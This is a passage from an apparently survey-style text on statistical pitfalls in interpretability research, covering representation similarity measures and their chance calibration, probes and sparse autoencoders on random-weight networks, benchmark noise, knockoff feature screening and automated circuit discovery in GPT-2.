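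In the follow-up *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama to make its number circles more regular, without training it on any answers. Accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training on the answers. This rise does not prove that regular circles improve arithmetic. When the researchers copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3%, and copying a random set of directions had the same negligible effect. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards the circles evidently changed other parts of the activations, and those changes produced most of the improvement.

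These experiments support different claims about the same periods. A spike shows only that a periodic pattern exists, and how often each number appears in the text is enough to produce one. A probe that succeeds on held-out numbers shows that the last digit can be decoded. Fu and colleagues found this in their Transformer but didn't test whether the network uses the digit. Only interventions can show that a model computes with the pattern, and the best ones predict a particular answer or error. The held-out helix test does this for addition in GPT-J, and the transfers between tasks and the removal of the two period-2 neurons do it for Llama.

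## Similarity between the representations of different models

A pattern looks less like a coincidence if several separately trained models share it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and larger models recover more of the world behind them.

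Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the representations of models that did well on many tasks were more alike than those of weak models. They also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions of those images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

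### Two measures on six inputs

Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions and nothing links the first dimension of one to the first dimension of the other. They compare the relations among inputs instead. Suppose two models each have a single dimension and place six inputs as follows:

| Input | Vision model | Language model |
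|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 20 |
| Bus | 11 | 21 |
| Apple | 20 | 10 |
| Pear | 21 | 11 |

The mutual nearest neighbours score is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, the score here is 1, since the nearest-neighbour pairs in both models are cat and dog, car and bus, and apple and pear.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of distances. The analyst subtracts each model's average activation and computes the inner product of every pair of inputs, which gives one six-by-six table per model. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as two long lists of numbers. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per input, then

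CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. With one dimension per model, this is the squared correlation between the two columns above, or 0.25. The score is low because the models disagree about whether vehicles or fruit lie in the middle. CKA depends mostly on the large-scale layout, so it can also be close to 1 when the nearest neighbours differ.

### Chance levels and width

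Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the number of dimensions even when two models are unrelated. Up to a constant factor, the numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared covariances between every dimension of one model and every dimension of the other. If the models are unrelated and every dimension has variance 1, each covariance averages zero, but its square averages 1/(n − 1) in a sample of n inputs. The sum has d_x d_y of these squares, where d_x and d_y are the models' widths, so this total, called the interaction energy, averages d_x d_y/(n − 1).

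CKA divides the energy by similar totals for each model with itself. For random Gaussian activations of equal width d, the result is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, unrelated models get these scores:

| Width of both models | Interaction energy | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 16,400 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |

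The neighbour score has the same chance level at every width. If two models are unrelated, an input's ten neighbours in one model are no more likely than any other inputs to be among its ten neighbours in the other. Each has a chance of 10/1,023, or k/(n − 1) in general for k neighbours and n inputs. The highest score that Huh and colleagues reported for a vision model and a language model was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level.

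Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level of CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance level when inputs are shuffled, √(p_x p_y)/(n − 1), where p_x and p_y are the models' effective dimensions. The effective dimension is the square of the total variance across the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It is 1 if a single component has all the variance. Two layers with 4,096 dimensions but an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance level of 0.05 rather than 0.80.

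Width also inflates the scores of models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two models share a weak signal and the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA tends to 1 as the models get wider.

### Calibrating the best of many layer pairs

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so many, including Huh and colleagues, compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, while a 60-layer model and a 40-layer model have 2,400. By chance alone, the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs, as in the search through attention heads described earlier. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models, the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with 2.

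With 1,024 inputs, random variation alone adds little to the highest score. A debiased version of CKA has a chance level of zero, and Shi and colleagues' formula gives its chance scores a standard deviation of about 0.0014. The highest of 2,400 such scores would be about 0.005. Depth matters more for ordinary CKA because real layers differ in effective dimension, and a deeper model is more likely to include a layer with a high chance level.

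Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together:

1. Score every layer pair with the correct captions and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Score every layer pair again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are, for example, 500 shuffled maxima.
5. Sort these together with the real maximum and take the 476th of the 501 values as the threshold τ, which corresponds to a 5% error rate.
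6. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

The last step keeps a perfect score at 1, but it can change the order of two results. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.35 with a threshold of 0.15 becomes 0.24.

Step 3 matters most because it repeats the whole search after each shuffle, as the permutation test for attention heads does, so the null distribution accounts for the choice of the best layer pair. In the simulations, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still gave scores that rose with depth. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. For CKA and the neighbour score, a shuffle only relabels the inputs, and comparing two models takes a few seconds.

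### Results for 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models and 17 vision models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the language models' capability and their similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
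| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

"Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: An Aristotelian View" concludes that the evidence for convergence in global layout largely disappears once similarity scores are calibrated against chance, while agreement about which inputs are neighbours still grows with capability. The paper presents this narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, used mutual nearest neighbours for their main experiments, so that evidence still holds after calibration.

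Calibration removed mostly the trend rather than the similarity. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbours. Even the trend did not vanish for ordinary CKA, where the correlation was a moderate 0.45.

The result for debiased CKA is puzzling because debiased CKA already has a chance level of zero, so calibration should change it very little. Shi and colleagues, who measured trends within families of language models, found that calibration moved the trend for debiased CKA by 0.06 or less. The two analyses must differ a great deal, either in how they measure a trend or in some other way.

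Gröger and colleagues also report that the models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that a version of CKA with a very narrow kernel, which counts only inputs that are extremely close together, gave calibrated scores around zero. But the raw scores were near 1, because with a kernel that narrow, each input is similar almost only to itself, and the two models' tables of similarities look alike however the analyst pairs the inputs. The test therefore has little power to detect agreement about distances.

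### Structure, distances and the choice of layers

In the calibrated comparison, the neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these differences with a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the same calibration, this score rose with capability much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

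You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. The neighbour score kept 85.6% of its original value at their loosest setting, 39.2% at a setting ten times stricter, and 5.8% at one a hundred times stricter. The figures for the tree were similar. The trend with capability also weakened, which is more informative than the drop in scores because stricter weights can only lower a score.

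The strictest of these three settings cuts a link's weight by almost two thirds for a mismatch of only 1%, so the fall to 5.8% does not necessarily mean near-total disagreement about distances. All three figures for neighbours fit a simple model in which the lengths of shared links differ by roughly 16% on average. Whether that is good agreement depends on how much the distances between neighbours vary.

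The tree also captures less global structure than it seems to, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their vision–language comparisons, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were of this kind. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, usually agreed more than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

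They also challenge the finding that global convergence disappears. They measured the trend in CKA with model size within four families of language models:

| Family | Trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold for the best layer pair closely follows the highest chance level among all the pairs, and the pair with that level may not be the best real match. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and a large model's is 0.45, and both come from layers with a chance level of 0.05. If the highest chance level among all the pairs is 0.10 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one, the calibrated scores are about 0.33 and 0.27. The large model then looks less similar, although its best score is further above the chance level for its layers. The calibration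 is still a valid test of whether two models have anything in common, but it is a questionable way to rank models by similarity.

When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be significant. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

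Preprocessing can matter just as much. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before scaling each activation to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trend at the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour-based measure. Calibration doesn't protect against this, because it applies the same preprocessing to the real and the shuffled data.

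### What shuffled captions cannot rule out

A score above the shuffled baseline shows only that the two models' representations are related in some way. Grouping inputs by broad topic would be enough to produce such a score. Suppose both models group the 1,024 inputs into the same 16 topics of 64 inputs each, and that in each model an input's 10 nearest neighbours are a random selection from the other 63 inputs in its topic. The expected neighbour score is then 10/63, or 0.16, the same as the highest score that Huh and colleagues reported.

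Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how fine-grained the agreement between models is by adding more inputs. An input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a set of 1,024, but in a set of 15 million they are much closer matches. For one vision model and one language model, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. The score was stable when they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the inputs.

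Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so a larger set doesn't bring every score close to zero. A score of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level for 15 million inputs, so it would pass any shuffle test even though the two models share less than 1% of their neighbours.

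With a million inputs and k = 10, the tendency of better language models to agree more with the vision model also disappeared. It returned when k was 1% of the inputs. Koepke and colleagues therefore suspect that the "local" agreement that survives calibration is really agreement about broad categories.

Their other experiments suggest that the models share more than categories. They used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes, with long captions written by Google's Gemini. Within a class, a vision model and a language model ranked the distances between inputs similarly, with 77–85% as much agreement as two vision models. A calibration that shuffled captions only among images of the same class could test for such agreement directly.

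Huh and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms, although Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of Huh's coauthors, for discussing their disagreements. Huh and colleagues had anticipated some of the problems in their original paper. They left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. They also warned that images and text carry different information, and that researchers' preference for humanlike systems could push models towards similar representations.

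Shared training data is harder to rule out. Koepke and colleagues note that overlapping internet data should make us expect agreement on broad categories. Models in one family usually learn from much the same text, so similarity between several sizes from that family is not independent evidence that they reflect a common reality. Vision models and language models also have a common source, since people choose which photographs to take and publish, and they write about many of the same things. Similarity from this source would pass a shuffle test, as would the map of cities that a network could learn from newspapers, so the score can't distinguish it from knowledge of the world.

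*Reality and Practice*, a philosophical response to the hypothesis, points out that in the mathematical analysis by Huh and colleagues, models converge on a statistic of how often things occur together in the data. The work on calendar circles showed that word counts alone can produce a circle of months, so a shared statistic of this kind need not reflect anything beyond the data. One way to test whether it does would be to train models on separate collections of text and images, with a chosen association, such as that between beaches and sunshine, reversed in one of them. If each model's representations followed its own collection, the usual similarity between models would be due at least partly to shared data.

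Models that process the same inputs can also have similar representations without having learned anything. A random linear map whose output has as many dimensions as its input roughly preserves the distances between inputs, and the outputs of two such maps have a CKA of about 0.5 regardless of the number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated CKA scores of zero when they fed identical random inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks, but for linear networks this can happen only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the outputs. The problem matters less for comparisons between language and vision, because captions and pixels don't share a geometry that random maps could preserve. But the 78 vision models all processed the same photographs, so researchers would need to compare them with untrained networks to find out how much of their similarity comes from training.

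## Interpretable features in networks with random weights

Researchers have compared the results of probes and sparse autoencoders, two of the most common interpretability tools, on trained and untrained networks. An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing, so any structure a tool finds in it must come from the input, the architecture or the tool itself.

### What a probe can fit

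A linear probe on d-dimensional activations has d + 1 adjustable numbers, one weight per dimension and an offset. Requiring it to output exactly +1 for some examples and −1 for the others gives one linear equation per example, and d + 1 unknowns can satisfy d + 1 equations. The probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples perfectly, provided their activations are in general position (no three on one line, for example). A probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can fit 1,000 such examples even if a coin toss decided their labels.

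A linear probe only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, so it can often fit many more examples than it has parameters. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a random labelling of 2(d + 1) points in d dimensions has a 50% chance of being linearly separable. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,194 examples.

For small datasets, a probe's accuracy on its training examples is nearly meaningless, so researchers report accuracy on held-out examples, where a probe trained on coin-toss labels scores about 50%. Higher held-out accuracy shows only that the activations carry information about the label, and activations in a network with random weights can carry plenty of it.

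Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT after replacing all its weights with random ones. They gave it 300 film reviews, averaged each layer's activations over the words of a review, and computed principal components. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05. These correlations are weak, and the researchers expect them to disappear under a correction for multiple comparisons. They deliberately left out this correction to imitate the salmon study. They also trained a probe on each layer, and these probes performed better than chance under cross-validation.

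The probes can succeed because even an untrained BERT gives each word its own fixed vector. The average over a review is a sum of these vectors, each weighted by how often its word occurs. Random vectors in BERT's 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the inner product of this average with the vector for "terrible" is roughly that word's share of the review. A probe that points towards "terrible" and "boring" and away from "wonderful" in effect counts these words, and word counts predict sentiment fairly well. The random layers distort this information without removing it.

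### Random networks as the baseline

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing a probe's score with those of probes on randomised networks rather than with random guessing. The analyst makes copies of the network with fresh random weights, trains a probe on each, and counts how many of these probes score at least as well as the one on the trained network. This count gives a p-value, as in a permutation test, with the copies in place of shuffles.

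A further test compared a trained BERT with 20 copies that had random weights, on three tasks. For sentiment, tested on 1,000 reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies, though the trained network's advantage over them grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant against the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than against guessing.

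The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Predictions from the word vectors alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations. By the final layers, the trained model outperformed the randomised copies by about 25 standard deviations. Some of the location information is therefore already in the word vectors, and the trained layers add to it.

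Twenty copies are too few for a sensitive test. The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result becomes non-significant if even one random copy matches the trained network. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 copies. The sentiment result shows that a comparison with guessing greatly exaggerates what a probe reveals about training, but with so few copies it can't rule out that training taught BERT something about sentiment.

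### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its features have clear meanings. Since an autoencoder may have hundreds of thousands of features, another language model reads the passages in which each feature is most active and writes a short explanation, such as "words for family members". In a common test of these explanations, called fuzzing, a model sees passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

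Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

| Version | Token vectors | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
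| Fully re-randomised | Random | Random |
| Layers re-randomised | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | Fresh noise at every occurrence | Trained |

In the two re-randomised versions, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. This matters because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. On several measures, the re-randomised versions were more like the trained model than the step-0 version was.

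In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and all three random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random and trained versions about equally well. The gap in interpretability scores was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random models, and that autoencoders for a chess-playing model did much better when the model was trained.

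Random networks may score so well because many of their features detect single tokens, which makes them easy to explain and check. At layer 20 of the fully re-randomised model, one feature responds to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, at layer 4, responds to "Christian" in passages about both church leaders and Hans Christian Andersen. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a token's vector survives through many random layers. The dictionary for the largest model has about 262,000 entries, or five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary, which leaves ample room for single-token features. The control fits this explanation, because a token whose vector changes at every occurrence can't have its own feature.

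The argument extends beyond single tokens. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. A random matrix W turns it into Wx = a₁Wf₁ + a₂Wf₂, which is also a sum of a few directions, with the same coefficients. An autoencoder can therefore find the input's sparse structure in the output. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks can also make inputs look sparser than they are. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

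One of their measurements did separate trained from random networks. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is 0 bits if the feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained model and tended to stay lower in the random ones. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, since the control had it throughout. But only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, meaning they responded to many different tokens and could still be described by a short explanation. The average score doesn't reveal these features because it also includes the many that detect single tokens.

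### Known features and random directions

The true features of a real network are unknown, so an autoencoder's dictionary cannot be checked against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made synthetic activations using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four designs of autoencoder, each with 3,200 dictionary entries, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with any entry was above 0.8. Chance matches are not a concern at this cutoff, because the best match among 3,200 random entries would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

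When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The designs had found the most common features and missed the rest. In Korznikov and colleagues' distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can miss most features and still reconstruct much of the data.

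Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200). Those three still explained about 67% of the variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct well even when it is almost entirely wrong.

The synthetic test is simpler than real data because its features occur independently, but they also interfere with each other more. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference on each feature is about 0.44 of its size. If Gemma-2-2B has 160 features active in 2,304 dimensions, the number assumed for one of the autoencoders in the same study, the figure is about 0.26. The recovery rates may therefore be too low for language models.

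For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one baseline, the decoder vectors keep their random starting directions and only the encoder learns. In another, the encoder's directions stay random, so training can adjust a threshold but not otherwise change what each feature responds to. In the third, the decoder vectors can move, but their cosine similarity with their starting directions must stay at or above 0.8.

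They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on interpretability and two other tests. The probing test picks the single feature that best tracks a concept, such as a person's profession, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. The causal editing test copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

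In Korznikov and colleagues' summary of the results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and full training scored 0.90. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on every test. The table gives the averages for one design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
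|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baseline that did best on editing is also the least random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each decoder vector turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector starts almost perpendicular to any given feature, and turning 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.6, or 29 times the standard deviation for random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a vector has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 may be enough to represent much of what training has found. Consistent with this, the editing score fell to 0.68 when they tightened the limit to 0.95, and it was about 0.55 with a fully random decoder.

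Another weakness of the editing test is that an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it fails completely at the first half of the task and succeeds completely at the second. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every autoencoder, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One baseline in Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The small gaps between trained and random autoencoders at those layers are therefore not evidence that random ones can edit facts.

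Korznikov and colleagues compared the baselines with full training 30 times on each measure, using three training runs per version. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining cases as ties, so it is too strong to say that the baselines match full training. The results still show that an autoencoder with a random half can score well above chance. In the probing test, this is partly because the search covers 73,728 features, and a few of them will track almost any concept, whatever their directions.

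### Noise in the benchmark

Several of these tests belong to SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. He used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

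| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues reported a probing gap of 0.69 against 0.72, which would be within the noise for a single run of the five-dataset test. Such a test can neither confirm that training helps nor show that it doesn't.

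The last two tests in the table have worse problems than noise. In spurious correlation removal, the analyst trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most important to one class and checks whether probes for other classes still work. When the tests removed 500 features, scores on both fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

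Chanin also used synthetic data with 16,384 known features, so he could build a perfect autoencoder from 4,096 of the true directions. At its usual setting, the spurious correlation test ranked this autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on the perturbation test correlated at −0.03 with how closely the trained dictionaries matched the true features. Ordinary probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87. But nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% on the easiest version of the probing test, even though their dictionaries differed widely in quality.

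Most published improvements to autoencoders are small changes to a design, so Chanin also compared four variants of one design, with three training runs each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were larger than chance. Four of those 7 measure reconstruction, and the synthetic experiments had already shown that an autoencoder can reconstruct well with a wrong dictionary. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. If a researcher trains each variant once and reports the best on such a measure, the result depends mostly on the random seed.

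### Whether the features are at fault

Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This position is logically sound, because a score that doesn't distinguish trained networks from random ones doesn't show that the two kinds of network have similar features. The entropy measurements show that some of the features differ. Borobia and colleagues compared a trained model with a random copy and found that the geometry of the dictionaries differed too.

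Despite this reply, an average interpretability of 0.90 still doesn't show that the network learned the features. Three of the four designs also failed to find the true features in synthetic data, even when those features were equally common. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features reappeared when they retrained the same autoencoder with another seed. A feature that depends on the seed is hard to regard as one of the network's own units, though it may still be useful for describing the network's activity.

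A claim about a particular feature can still be well supported, regardless of any average score, if the feature responds to many different words with the same meaning, has no counterpart in a randomised network and changes the model's output as predicted. But searching a large dictionary for such features means screening thousands of candidates, which brings back the problem of multiple comparisons.

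### Screening features with knockoffs

One way to control false discoveries in such a screen is to give every feature a decoy, which statisticians call a knockoff. A knockoff is an artificial variable that the analyst generates without looking at the labels and that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.

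The analyst fits one model that predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs together. For each feature j, the statistic W_j is the size of the feature's coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient. If the feature adds nothing to the prediction beyond what the other features provide, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To keep the false discovery rate below q, the analyst finds the smallest threshold t for which

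(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the features with W at or above t. Unlike the usual proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, this one doesn't need the features to be independent or positively related.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to sentiment in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, too many to estimate their correlations reliably, so he kept the 512 with the highest average activity. With q set to 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features could have had values of −0.158 or below, since (11 + 1)/129 is 9.3% and (12 + 1)/129 is just over 10%.

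Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail when its effect is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences or when a near-duplicate already supplies the same information. He also regards the features with the most negative values as misleading, but such values are expected by chance, and the method uses them to count false discoveries.

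The 10% guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, not to this set of 129, and it holds only if the knockoffs have the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero. Autoencoder features are never negative, and even one of his ten strongest was zero on about 95% of the inputs. He also drew the knockoffs only once, and another draw could select a somewhat different set of features.

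Even with ideal knockoffs, the method protects only against chance associations. In a network with random weights, a feature that detects the word "terrible" really is associated with negative reviews, so it should pass the screen. Enkhbayar screened only a trained network. Repeating the screen on randomised copies of Pythia would show how many features pass only because they detect words.

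## Circuits that change with the analyst's settings

A claim about a circuit is more ambitious than a claim about a single feature, because it covers many components and the connections between them. To find a circuit, researchers score thousands of connections and keep those that pass a threshold. They choose how to disturb the model, how to measure the effect and where to set the threshold, and different choices can produce very different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model.

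### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence comes from one task. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should predict "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this task indirect object identification and studied how GPT-2 small does it.

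The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher on 99.3% of the prompts.

Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others steer later heads away from "John", and a group called name movers attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. Backup name movers normally do little, but they take over the copying if a researcher ablates the regular ones, so a component's importance depends on which others are working. Negative name movers lower the scores of the names they attend to, which works against the right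 answer.

Wang and colleagues checked the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name occurs twice. The circuit could still do most of the task, though it failed the most demanding of their tests.

### From scores to a circuit

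Automated methods treat the model as a set of components joined by edges. Each attention head or MLP adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so every component has an edge to every later one. Attention heads have three separate inputs, each with its own edges. GPT-2 small has 31,320 edges into attention heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, or 32,491 in all.

To score an edge, an analyst runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with three different names. The analyst then repeats the normal run but replaces whatever passes along that edge with its value from the corrupted run. The score is the resulting drop in some metric M:

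score = M(normal run) − M(run with the edge patched)

If M is the logit difference and patching lowers it from 3.5 to 3.1, the edge scores 0.4.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time and measuring how much further the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search. The edges left unpatched at the end form the circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must name a later year than the one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

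The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because the model performs just as well without it. Removing B would then hurt performance, so ACDC keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, varied the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer while keeping the threshold fixed. The circuits for indirect object identification had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

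Patching every edge separately takes a long time. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by the metric's sensitivity to that activation. This estimates all the scores at once, but it assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, which is often untrue in real networks.

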